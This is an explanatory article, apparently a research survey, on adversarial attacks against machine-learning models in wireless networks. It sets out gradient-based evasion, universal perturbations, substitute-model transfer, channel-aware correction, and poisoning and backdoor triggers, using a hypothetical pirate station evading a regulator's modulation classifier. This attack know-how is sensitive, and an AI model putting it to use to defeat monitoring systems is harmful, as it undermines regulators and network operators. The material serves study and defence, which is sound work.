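# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in wireless networks: signal classifiers, traffic classifiers and resource allocation

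## Learned models in wireless networks and the ways to attack them

Adversarial attacks on machine learning manipulate a model's inputs or training data to make it give wrong answers. In wireless networks, most target one of three kinds of model. Modulation classifiers identify the scheme a radio signal uses to carry data. Traffic classifiers infer which application or website someone is using from the observable pattern of encrypted packets. Resource-allocation models divide spectrum, power and capacity among users. In an early and influential demonstration, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) misled a modulation classifier by adding a signal weaker than the background noise, as described in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*.

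Many of the attack techniques come from research on image recognition, but radio signals and packets differ from images and from each other. A receiver records the sum of everything that reaches its antenna, so an attacker can alter the recording by transmitting. A changed packet must still be valid and deliver its contents, so an attacker has far fewer changes to choose from.

### Radio signals and modulation

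A transmitter sends a steady wave, the carrier, and varies its amplitude and its phase (the position within the wave's cycle) to convey data. The receiver removes the carrier and records two numbers at regular instants, which together form an I/Q sample. The in-phase component, I, measures how much of the wave lines up with a reference wave, and the quadrature component, Q, measures how much lines up with the same reference shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If the sample is plotted as a point on a plane, the point's distance from the origin, √(I² + Q²), is the signal's amplitude and its angle is the phase. A sample with I = 3 and Q = 4 has an amplitude of 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees.

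Modulation is the rule that turns bits into points on this plane. Engineers call each transmitted point a symbol. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two points on opposite sides of the origin, so each symbol carries one bit. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four points evenly spaced on a circle, so each symbol carries two bits. Sixteen-point quadrature amplitude modulation (16-QAM) uses a four-by-four grid, so each symbol carries four bits, encoded in both amplitude and phase. Denser patterns carry more data but leave less room for error. At an average power of 1, neighbouring points are 2 apart in BPSK, about 1.41 in QPSK and about 0.63 in 16-QAM.

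The room for error matters because of noise. The simplest description of reception, which O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, take as their starting point, is

r(t) = c · s(t) + n(t),

where s is the transmitted signal, c the loss on the way, n the random noise of the receiver's electronics and r the recording. Real channels are worse. The clocks of transmitter and receiver drift apart, which rotates the points around the origin, and echoes from buildings and vehicles arrive late and overlap with the direct signal, an effect that engineers call multipath fading.

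The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, usually given in decibels as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At 20 dB the signal is a hundred times as strong as the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the signal has a hundredth of the noise's power. The definition varies between papers. Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* that some datasets fix the energy per bit and others the energy per symbol. With the energy per bit fixed, a 16-QAM symbol gets twice the energy of a QPSK symbol because it carries twice as many bits, so a model can learn to tell the two apart by signal power.

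A receiver needs to recognise the modulation of a signal when it listens to other people's transmissions. On an ordinary link, the protocol settles the modulation in advance. O'Shea and colleagues consider dynamic spectrum access, in which a radio looks for unused frequencies and must first find out whether the emitters around it are broadcasters, phones or radars. Regulators who look for unauthorised transmitters face a similar task. Before neural networks, engineers classified signals by statistics computed with hand-designed formulas. O'Shea and colleagues instead trained a network on the raw I/Q samples. At low SNR, it performed as well as the older methods even when its signals were 2.5 to 5 dB weaker than theirs.

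### Packets, flows and what encryption leaves visible

Above the radio layer, data travels in packets. Each packet has a header, which contains the addresses the network needs to deliver it, and a payload, which contains the content. A flow is the series of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection.

Encryption hides a packet's payload from an observer on the path, but the observer can still see the packet's length, timing and direction. Suppose a phone exchanges packets of the following sizes in bytes, with plus for sent and minus for received: +600, −1,400, −1,400, −900, +80. This looks like a short request followed by a larger reply. A video stream would show long runs of large incoming packets, and a chat would show small packets in both directions with pauses. Traffic classifiers use these sequences, or summaries of them such as counts and averages.

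Senders can pad their packets to a common size, but this wastes capacity. Tor, a network that protects anonymity by relaying traffic through several computers, packs data into cells of equal size. This removes much of the information in packet sizes, but an observer can still see the packets' times, directions and counts.

### Sharing out a cell's capacity

In a cellular network, a base station serves many phones over a limited band of frequencies. Many times a second, it allocates resources by deciding which times and frequencies each phone may use, and at what power. Resource allocation also includes the operator's slower decisions about how to spread users among neighbouring cells and how much capacity to set aside for each network slice, a share of the physical network reserved for one kind of service. Ericsson's *AI/ML Load Balancing TP*, a draft text for the mobile standards body 3GPP,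 aims to spread load evenly among cells or move traffic out of congested ones, for instance by adjusting the settings that govern when a phone passes from one cell to the next. A learned model can take measurements of load and signal quality and output the allocation, or a forecast on which to base it. Its mistakes reduce speed, drop users or waste power, so label accuracy is often the wrong measure for an attack on it.

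### Classifiers, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes numbers and returns a score for every possible label. The predicted label is the one with the highest score, and many neural networks scale the scores so they add up to 1, like probabilities.

The loss is a single number for how wrong the scores are on an example whose true label is known. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the true label. If a QPSK recording gets a score of 0.9 for QPSK, the loss is about 0.11; at a score of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss: for each number that one could change, how fast the loss rises when that number goes up slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's internal weights. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, write the update as

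w ← w − δ · ∂L/∂w,

with L for the loss, w for a weight and δ for a small step size. Repeated over many examples, these steps bring the loss down.

The gradient of the loss can be computed with respect to the input as well as the weights. Someone with a copy of the trained model can hold the weights fixed and use the input gradient to find which small changes in the I/Q samples would raise the loss fastest. Many evasion attacks start from that calculation.

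### Three attacks on one receiver

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks during training from attacks on a model already in use. One hypothetical example will illustrate all the terms. A regulator monitors a band licensed only for QPSK transmissions. Its receiver runs a modulation classifier and raises an alarm if it detects any other modulation. The operator of a pirate station transmits 16-QAM and wants the classifier to output "QPSK".

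In an evasion attack, the pirate adds a weak, carefully computed signal to its own transmission, or has a second transmitter send one, so that the received I/Q samples fall on the QPSK side of the model's decision boundary. The attack does not change the classifier, which works as before once the added signal stops.

In a poisoning attack, the pirate acts earlier. If the regulator trains its model on recordings from volunteers, the pirate can contribute 16-QAM recordings labelled "QPSK", so that the trained model confuses the two schemes. The pirate can then transmit normally, but the model also misclassifies other 16-QAM stations, and the regulator may notice the errors in a routine test. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output for a few chosen samples. They trace the first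 known poisoning attack to 2006, when attackers fed misleading network flows to Polygraph, a system that derived signatures of computer worms from the traffic it observed.

In the NIST taxonomy, a backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning, and it is the only class of attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the inputs in use. The pirate contributes recordings that contain a trigger, such as a faint tone at a fixed frequency, and labels them "QPSK". The model learns to connect the tone with that label. It still identifies ordinary 16-QAM correctly, so routine tests reveal no problem, but it labels the pirate's transmission "QPSK" when the pirate adds the tone. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training code, particularly when an outside firm does the training. Some papers call a backdoor a Trojan.

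In this example, the pirate chose the labels. If the regulator's own engineers label every recording, the pirate can no longer do that but can still mount a clean-label attack. The pirate contributes genuine QPSK recordings with the tone added, and the engineers correctly label them as QPSK. If the model learns to associate the tone with QPSK, it may later classify a 16-QAM signal with the tone as QPSK. Vassilev and colleagues consider clean-label attacks more realistic, though these attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

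### Knowledge and measures

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST's taxonomy places gray-box attacks between the two, for example when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues admit that the white-box assumption is very strong, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

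These categories are harder to apply to radio. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries to the model, but a monitoring receiver does not send its classifications back to the station it is monitoring. An attacker at that station may have to train a substitute model and hope that signals that fool it also fool the real one, which happens surprisingly often. Sadeghi and Larsson note that, besides knowledge of the model, their basic attack assumes that the attacker knows the exact signal and transmits in sync with it. The label "white-box" on a radio paper does not show whether its attack relies on these two further assumptions.

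A backdoor is evaluated by two measures together. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. The accuracy on clean data is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly. Suppose the regulator's training set has 10,000 recordings and the pirate supplied 300 of them, a poisoning rate of 3%. In a test, the model labels 940 of 1,000 16-QAM recordings with the tone as QPSK, an attack success rate of 94%. Its accuracy on clean data is 85%, against 86% for a model trained without the pirate's recordings, so the backdoor is successful. Both measures are needed because a model that always output "QPSK" would have a 100% attack success rate, but the regulator would immediately notice that it was useless.

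The success rate needs a baseline too. If the model already mistakes 60 of those 1,000 recordings for QPSK when the tone is absent, the trigger accounts for at most the number of successes above 60. The baseline matters in radio because even a classifier that has not been attacked makes many errors at low SNR.

### RML2016.10a and VT-CNN2

Much of the early research uses one dataset, RML2016.10a, and one network, VT-CNN2. O'Shea and West simulated all of the data. The digital signals carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all symbols are equally likely, and the analog signals carry an episode of the podcast *Serial*. They passed the signals through a simulated channel with clock drift, fading and noise, and scaled each example to the same energy.

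According to Sadeghi and Larsson, the dataset contains 220,000 recordings of 11 modulations, eight digital and three analog, at 20 SNR levels from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. Each combination of modulation and SNR has an average of 1,000 recordings. Each recording consists of 128 I/Q pairs, so the classifier's input is 256 numbers. Random guessing among the 11 modulations would be right about 9% of the time.

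VT-CNN2 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the recording and responds to short patterns wherever they occur. O'Shea and colleagues describe its four layers: 256 filters that each span three successive values of I or of Q, 80 filters that combine I with Q, 256 fully connected units, and an output layer with one score per modulation. Their widely cited accuracy of 87.4% comes from an earlier dataset, RML2016.04C, rather than RML2016.10a, according to DeepSig, the company that hosts the data. O'Shea and West write that they had not tuned the network on the newer data. *Robust and Fast Automatic Modulation Classification with CNN under Multipath Fading Channels* (2019) reports maximum accuracies of 88.5% and 90.7% with other networks on a version of the data with ten modulations.

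Perfect accuracy was probably never possible, because some recordings are ambiguous. The eight points of 8PSK include the four of QPSK, and O'Shea and colleagues note that a short 8PSK recording may happen to use only those four. The analog recordings also contain silences, in which frequency and amplitude modulation look alike.

Boegner and colleagues find deeper faults in the 2016 data. The same simulated impairments are applied to every modulation, so a model may learn to compensate for that one channel instead of learning what distinguishes the signals. They also consider the faintest recordings unlearnable, yet researchers often leave them in the training set. DeepSig itself now offers the files for historical and educational use and recommends that engineers build new datasets from real recordings. These faults don't invalidate attacks on VT-CNN2, but they make a percentage from this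 benchmark weak evidence about a receiver trained on real signals. An average over all SNR levels also includes many recordings that noise had already spoiled.

### Which models are in use

Learned models are now an ordinary part of the mobile standards, which 3GPP issues in numbered releases. 3G4G's *3GPP Release 19 Description and Summary* (2026) has a chapter of eight entries on artificial intelligence. In 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the overall description of the 5G radio network, machine learning on the radio link is used for beam management (aiming the antennas' energy at a phone), predicting the channel's state, and positioning. Modulation classification is not among the specified uses. The base station tells each phone which modulation to expect, so the phone doesn't need to guess. Modulation classifiers are instead used in monitoring equipment, including commercial products such as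 DeepSig's OmniSIG.

Resource allocation is better established in the standards. For the radio access network (the base stations and their control), 3GPP lists energy saving, load balancing, mobility, network slicing, and coverage and capacity as uses of machine learning. The European standards body ETSI describes a related case in its document 104 226, in which a control program (an rApp) applies a learned model to performance measurements and adjusts the resources of each slice.

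In the core network, which connects the base stations to the internet and to each other, learned models are used mainly in the Network Data Analytics Function. Taksande, Kiran and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* that under Release 19 this function can predict the quality a user will experience under different settings, which avoids repeated trial and error. It can also help predict surges of signalling traffic, and it already provided analytics on suspected denial-of-service attacks before Release 19. These are the functions in the standard most similar to a traffic classifier.

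Taksande and colleagues describe a new feature that lets an outside application, even one the operator does not host, help train a shared model without handing over its raw data. The standard requires the exchange to be encrypted and the party that coordinates the training to be authorised. These measures keep out unauthorised parties, but they cannot show whether an admitted participant is supplying poisoned data.

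The public documents contain much less information about whether operators have switched these functions on. *Advanced Technologies for Network Energy Saving, Load Balancing, and High Densification*, by Kurita, Sichijo and colleagues at the Japanese operator NTT Docomo, covers the Release 18 specifications rather than the performance of a live network. For 6G, even the list of uses is still open, and Lenovo's *Consideration on 6G AI use cases* was a proposal to a 3GPP meeting in February 2026. Help Net Security's *6G network design puts AI at the center of spectrum* covers a survey from Harokopio University of Athens that includes learned spectrum allocation in the design of networks expected over the coming decade and lists data poisoning among the risks.

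## How a small added signal misleads a modulation classifier

An evasion attack on a modulation classifier is a search for a weak signal. The attacker wants the classifier to change its label when that signal is present, and wants to spend as little power as possible. Sadeghi and Larsson write the search as an optimisation problem. Call the recording x, a list of 256 numbers, and the perturbation r, a list of the same length. The attacker looks for

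the r with the smallest ‖r‖ for which label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A signal's power is proportional to that sum, so the shortest perturbation also has the least power. Some later experiments instead limit how much any single entry can change, as is common in image recognition.

For a neural network, the exact problem is difficult to solve in practice. Attackers settle for approximations based on the input gradient.

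### The fast gradient method

A perturbation that raises the loss far enough changes the label. The fast gradient method replaces the loss with a straight-line estimate. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the recording. For a short perturbation r,

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r · g,

where r · g means multiplying each entry of r by the matching entry of g and adding up the products. L(x) is fixed, so the attacker has to make r · g as large as possible with a perturbation of a given length ε. The product equals ‖r‖ times ‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when r points the same way as g. The best choice is therefore

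r = ε · g / ‖g‖.

Suppose a recording had only one I/Q pair and the gradient were (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives r = (0.06, −0.08), and the estimated loss rises by 0.05. An attacker who put the same power into I alone, with r = (0.1, 0), would raise it by only 0.03.

This version is non-targeted, which means that any wrong label will do. The pirate station from the earlier example needs more than that, since "64-QAM" would set off the regulator's alarm just as "16-QAM" would. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss as if "QPSK" were the correct label, and moves the recording in the direction that lowers it:

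r = −ε · g_target / ‖g_target‖.

### Trying every label and finding the least power

The straight-line estimate is reliable only near the original recording. A single step of fixed length can stop short of the decision boundary or go far past it, and Sadeghi and Larsson consider the method coarse and too often unsuccessful. Their refinement runs the targeted version once for every label and finds the least power needed in each direction to mislead the classifier.

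It finds that power by bisection. Suppose the longest permitted perturbation has length 1. The algorithm first tries 0.5. If the label changes, the answer is at most 0.5, and the algorithm tries 0.25 next. If the label doesn't change at 0.25, the answer lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the algorithm tries 0.375. Each trial halves the interval, so seven trials narrow it to less than 0.01. After repeating this for every label, the algorithm keeps the direction that needed the shortest perturbation.

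The resulting signal is weak, but a weaker one may exist. The algorithm searches along only one straight line per label, and bisection relies on the assumption that a label, once changed, stays changed as the power increases. The power it finds is therefore an upper limit on what a better attack would need. The algorithm also accepts any wrong label. To get the label "QPSK", the pirate would have to search only in that label's direction and check for that label at each trial.

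### Power relative to the noise and to the signal

Image researchers look for changes too slight for a person to notice. For radio, Sadeghi and Larsson propose two ratios. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation's power divided by the noise power, and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the perturbation's power divided by the signal power. From the definition of SNR it follows that

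PNR = PSR × SNR,

and in decibels, where multiplication becomes addition,

PNR (dB) = PSR (dB) + SNR (dB).

If a signal has 100 units of power, the noise has 10 and the perturbation has 1, the SNR is 10 dB and the PSR is −20 dB. The PNR is −20 + 10 = −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power.

An attacker who works with stored recordings also needs to turn a chosen PNR into a length ε. A recording already contains both signal and noise, and its total power is SNR + 1 times the noise power. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, derive from this

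ε = √( PNR · ‖x‖² / (SNR + 1) ),

with both ratios as plain numbers. For a recording of length 1 at 10 dB SNR, a PNR of −10 dB gives ε = √(0.1/11), or about 0.095.

Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation quasi-imperceptible if its PNR is at most 0 dB, and Zhang and colleagues adopt the same threshold. This threshold is generous, because at 0 dB the perturbation doubles the unwanted power at the receiver, a 3 dB rise that a careful operator could measure. At −10 dB the rise is only about 0.4 dB.

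Sadeghi and Larsson tested their refined attack on VT-CNN2 at three SNR levels. At each level, the network misclassified every recording once the perturbation was about as strong as the noise. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise's power or less still reduced its accuracy considerably. The attacker knew the model and the exact recording, and computed a new perturbation for each recording.

### Why an aimed perturbation does more than noise

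VT-CNN2 was trained on very noisy recordings, but a small perturbation can still mislead it because of the perturbation's direction. A simple classifier is enough to show this effect.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 256 inputs by a weight, adds up the products and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. Every weight is +1/16 or −1/16, so the weight vector w has length 1. Adding a perturbation r to the input changes the total by w · r. An attacker who knows w can point r in the same direction. If r also has length 1, it equals w, so each of the 256 products in w · r is 1/256 and the total changes by 1, the length of r.

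Random noise of the same power has entries of about the same size, but their signs are unrelated to the weights. About half the products are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel, typically leaving a sum of size √256 × 1/256 = 1/16. To move the total as far as the aimed perturbation does, noise must have 16 times the amplitude, or 256 times the power (about 24 dB more). Even then, it pushes the total away from the boundary half the time.

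The advantage grows with the number of inputs. Each recording in RML2018.01A, a later DeepSig dataset, has 1,024 I/Q pairs, or 2,048 numbers, and the same calculation gives 33 dB.

The linear classifier in this toy case couldn't recognise modulations, because reversing the sign of every number in a QPSK recording changes the sign of the classifier's total but leaves the signal QPSK. In a neural network, the gradient also differs from one recording to the next, so the attacker has no single w to follow as the direction of attack.

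A 24 dB advantage over noise doesn't mean that a weak perturbation is enough to change the label. That depends on how close the signal is to the classifier's decision boundary. If the two labels stood for one fixed waveform and its exact negative, the best boundary would lie halfway between them, and even a perfectly aimed perturbation would have to be as strong as the signal to reach it. VT-CNN2 made errors under much weaker perturbations, so its boundaries must lie closer to the recordings than in this example.

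### One perturbation for many recordings

An attacker transmitting from elsewhere doesn't know exactly what the receiver is about to record. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) treats the assumption that the attacker knows this as impractical, partly because synchronisation is difficult. A universal perturbation avoids the problem because the attacker prepares a single fixed r in advance and adds it to whatever arrives.

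Sadeghi and Larsson compute their universal perturbation by principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which a set of points varies most. The attacker takes a sample of recordings, calculates the loss gradient for each and scales every gradient to length 1. The attacker then uses the analysis to find the direction v that maximizes the sum of the gradients' squared components along v, and multiplies v by the permitted length to get the perturbation.

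A small example shows why this works. Suppose three recordings have the gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The first principal direction is (1, 0). A step along it gives the largest possible rise in the linearised loss for the first recording and 80% of the largest possible rise for each of the others.

The method works only to the extent that the gradients agree in sign. Because it squares the components, it would choose the same direction if the third gradient in the example were (−0.8, 0.6), but a step along (1, 0) would then lower the third recording's loss and make misclassification less likely. The direction v and its opposite also fit the data equally well, and the published algorithm has no step for choosing between them, so an attacker would have to try both.

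In the experiments, the universal perturbation cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half at a PSR of −10 dB. If the SNR in that test was 10 dB, as it was in the timing runs, the perturbation was as strong as the noise. An attacker who knew each recording could make the network fail every time at that PSR, so the attack failed on roughly half the recordings because the attacker lacked that knowledge.

The principal-component method is also faster than an earlier method from image recognition. With 50 recordings on the same graphics card, it took 0.3 seconds at every power level, while the earlier method took 20.5 seconds for a PSR of −10 dB and 30.5 seconds for −20 dB. The earlier method builds a universal perturbation in rounds, computing a separate perturbation for every recording in each round. It also misled the network less often. Speed matters to an attacker who has to recompute the perturbation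 whenever conditions change, such as when there is a new channel.

Sadeghi and Larsson compared both methods with jamming, using Gaussian noise of the same power. The universal perturbation harmed the classifier far more than the noise did. This is a fair comparison of harm to the classifier per unit of power, but jamming requires no knowledge of any model, and enough noise also stops a receiver that uses no machine learning. The intended receiver already knows the modulation, so it may still be able to decode the data despite a weak perturbation aimed at a classifier.

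### Attacking without a copy of the model

An attacker using a universal perturbation does not need to know the recording, but still needs a model to compute gradients. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore trained a substitute, a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024, 1,024, 512 and 128 units and none of the convolutional filters that VT-CNN2 uses. They computed a universal perturbation for the substitute and added it to VT-CNN2's inputs, where it did about as much damage as one computed from VT-CNN2 itself.

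The linear example makes such transfer between different networks less surprising, because there the attacker needs only a rough copy of the model. Suppose the attacker has the wrong weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between it and the true one is only 0.25. A perturbation along the wrong vector still shifts the score by a quarter of the perturbation's length, compared with a sixteenth for noise of equal power, which is an advantage of 12 dB.

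An attacker who uses a substitute still needs some prior knowledge. They must collect and label recordings of the right kinds of signal, then train the substitute on the same task as the target. Sadeghi and Larsson do not state which recordings they used to train theirs. If they used the same dataset that VT-CNN2 was trained on, their attacker had an advantage over one who has only the signals they can receive over the air.

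In the same test, Sadeghi and Larsson also examined timing. A universal perturbation is a list of 256 numbers, and its first entry should line up with the first entry of the recording. An attacker who can't synchronise with the transmitter will miss by some random amount. They therefore shifted the perturbation by random amounts, moving whatever ran off the end back to the beginning, and found it nearly as harmful as before. This circular shift is a sensible model of an attacker who transmits the perturbation repeatedly without a gap, because any stretch of 128 I/Q samples then contains one complete, shifted copy.

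### Added to the input, not transmitted

All these results come from simulation. Sadeghi and Larsson added r directly to the classifier's input, so the perturbation arrived exactly as they had computed it. Over the air, echoes, clock drift and distance would change its shape and strength. Lu, Zhang and colleagues state in *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) that random channels often make conventional attacks ineffective in practice. PNR and PSR also describe power at the receiver, so a distant attacker must transmit at much higher power to reach the same ratios.

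Direct addition is realistic in one setting, the O-RAN architecture considered in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026). O-RAN is an open architecture for radio access networks that combines components from several vendors. These components exchange large amounts of I/Q data for processing and for training models. An attacker who reaches the data in storage or in transit between components can change the numbers directly, without sending a signal over a radio channel. However, this requires access to the operator's systems, while a radio attack is appealing because it requires only an antenna.

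### Transformers and other newer classifiers

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show that the weakness found in VT-CNN2, a small network from 2016, persists in newer classifiers built on transformers, at least when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. A transformer splits the recording into short pieces and learns how much weight each piece should give to every other, so it can relate distant parts of a signal.

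These evaluations mostly use a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small gradient steps and recalculates the gradient after each. If the total perturbation exceeds the permitted size, the attack scales or clips it back to the limit. Recalculating the gradient lets the attack follow a curved boundary that one straight step would miss.

Zhang and colleagues attacked transformers with 1,000 recordings from RML2016.10a at 10 dB SNR. They compared an undefended transformer, three existing defences and their new model, which has an extra output trained to detect attacks. An attack succeeded if the system neither labelled the recording correctly nor flagged it. At a PNR of 0 dB, the single-step fast gradient method succeeded on 58% to 73% of recordings against the undefended transformer and the existing defences, while PGD succeeded on almost 100%. Some of their apparent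 resistance to the single-step method therefore came from the weakness of that attack. PGD succeeded on only 32% of recordings against the new model, even though Zhang and colleagues had designed the attack to evade its detector as well.

The undefended transformer therefore did no better at a PNR of 0 dB than VT-CNN2 did in 2018. But both results come from the same simulated dataset. In *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider attack results on this dataset unconvincing. They found that many of its recordings of two analog modulations contain only noise or a flat line, even at SNRs from 4 to 18 dB.

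They instead collected more than 30 million samples from real transmissions, indoors and outdoors, with 21 modulations. They attacked both a transformer of their own design and an older convolutional network with ten steps of PGD:

| Model and setting | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Bit errors, no attack | Bit errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, outdoors | 92.57% | 11.70% | 2.67% | 39.37% |
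| Convolutional, outdoors | 87.57% | 9.67% | 3.87% | 49.37% |
| Transformer, indoors | 83.60% | 13.93% | 4.25% | 40.50% |
| Convolutional, indoors | 78.41% | 11.14% | 3.91% | 40.49% |

Without an attack, the transformer was about five percentage points more accurate than the convolutional network. Under attack, its lead fell to between two and three points, and neither model was useful. Random guessing among 21 modulations would be right about 5% of the time.

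A receiver that relies on the classifier's label decodes a mislabeled signal by the rule for the wrong modulation. The resulting 49% bit error rate is hardly better than random guessing. An ordinary 5G phone doesn't face this danger because it doesn't need to guess the modulation.

These results address the objection about simulated data because they use signals recorded after transmission over the air. The models were undefended, but Li and colleagues report up to 71.2% accuracy under attack after adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with correct labels to the training data.

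*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a residual network, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, on 24 modulations from RML2018.01A at 10 dB SNR. A second network, trained to remove perturbations, processes each signal before it reaches the classifier. With this defense, accuracy was 70% without an attack and 37% to 42% under PGD. A PGD variant that accumulates the gradients of earlier steps reduced accuracy to 23% at the highest attack strength.

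Liu and colleagues do not state the attack strength as a PNR or PSR, but they capped the change to each number at a value between 0.1 and 0.2. If the numbers in a recording had a root-mean-square value of 1, this would correspond to a PNR of at most about −10 to −4 dB. They also do not describe an attack computed through the denoising network. An attacker with full knowledge would use one, so accuracy under attack could be lower than reported.

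Size alone doesn't seem to make a model more robust. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) studies a related task, inferring human activity from measurements of the Wi-Fi channel. Simple networks often withstood perturbations better than deep ones, including a transformer. Universal perturbations severely reduced accuracy when the attacker could change the measurements freely, but had much less effect under physically motivated constraints.

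In 2018 Sadeghi and Larsson conjectured that other learned parts of a radio receiver would share this weakness. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) studies one such part, the decoder that recovers a message from a noisy received signal. The paper includes two universal attacks, one of which uses principal components to choose the direction of its perturbation, much as the 2018 method does.

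### Pretrained radio models

A newer kind of model first learns general features from a large collection of radio data. An engineer then adds a small output layer for modulation classification or another task. *IQFM A Wireless Foundational Model for I/Q Streams in AI-Native 6G* (2025) presents one such model for raw I/Q samples. Its tests, which include RML2016.10a, beam prediction and the identification of individual transmitters, measure how well the pretrained part, or encoder, works on new tasks with few labelled examples.

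Concern about wireless foundation models so far rests mostly on their structure. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) names adversarial robustness as one of their most important challenges. If one encoder serves communication, sensing, localisation and network management, a perturbation that disturbs its features may affect all four, whereas an attack on VT-CNN2 affects only modulation labels.

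Releasing the weights publicly would make an attack easier. An attacker who downloads the encoder can compute gradients through most of the target without seeing the output layer, and so has less need to train a substitute from scratch. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic cite the spread of open-source models as their reason for studying only white-box attacks.

An operator that trains the encoder further on its own data may still be vulnerable to such an attack. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports an image-recognition experiment in which an attack computed from the original encoder remained effective after users had trained the encoder further, because that training barely changed its weights. A radio encoder may behave differently, particularly if the operator's signals and channels are unlike those in the original training data.

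## Getting the perturbation through a real radio channel

The channel between an attacker's antenna and the receiver weakens the perturbation and shifts its phase, so the signal that reaches the classifier differs from the one the attacker sent. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* that earlier attacks on modulation classifiers had ignored this channel. Their tests were simulations, despite "over-the-air" in the title.

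### Two signals through two channels

Write s for the legitimate signal, d for the perturbation as the attacker transmits it, and n for the noise. The receiver records

y = h_s · s + h_d · d + n,

where h_s and h_d are the gains of the two channels. A gain is a complex number, which combines two effects. Its size multiplies the signal's amplitude, and its phase rotates every I/Q point around the origin by the same angle. If h_d has size 0.5 and phase 90 degrees, a transmitted point at (1, 0) arrives at (0, 0.5).

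Take the linear classifier from the previous section, with a weight vector of length 1, and an attacker who points d along the weights as if there were no channel. The perturbation then moves the classifier's score by

‖d‖ · |h_d| · cos φ,

where φ is the phase of h_d. At 0 degrees the attacker gets everything that the gain's size allows, and at 60 degrees half of it. At 90 degrees the perturbation has no effect on the score, and at 180 degrees it pushes the score the wrong way and makes the classifier surer of the correct label. If every phase is equally likely and the attacker doesn't know which one applies, the perturbation helps the classifier as often as it harms it.

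An attacker can make up for a small channel gain by transmitting with more power, but more power doesn't correct a phase error, and the phase is difficult to predict. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so lengthening a direct path by about 3 cm turns the phase by 90 degrees. Differences between the attacker's and receiver's clocks also change the phase. If their carrier frequencies differ by 1 kHz, the perturbation rotates by 46 degrees during a recording of 128 samples taken at a million samples per second.

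A neural network has curved boundaries between many labels, so a perturbation in the wrong direction may still produce some other incorrect label. The cosine rule is therefore only a rough guide for neural networks, but it explains most of the simulation results.

### Ignoring the channel and correcting for it

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, a longer paper by the same team, again attacks VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a, mostly at 10 dB SNR. The simulated channel combines Rayleigh fading (random changes in the signal when many echoes overlap), shadowing by obstacles, and path loss over ten times a reference distance. The path-loss exponent is 2.7, chosen to represent a city, which by the usual convention means that received power falls by a factor of about 500 over that distance.

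Kim and colleagues first sent Sadeghi and Larsson's refined attack through this channel without correction. At low PNR, the classifier was almost as accurate as with no attack. They then assumed that the attacker knows the channel exactly, and compared several ways to use that knowledge.

The obvious correction is channel inversion, in which the attacker divides each entry of the perturbation by its channel gain so that the ideal perturbation arrives, only scaled down. A second method, which Kim and colleagues call the maximum received perturbation power attack, multiplies each entry by the gain's complex conjugate, which has the same magnitude and the opposite phase. The phases then cancel on arrival, and most of the power goes to entries with high channel gain.

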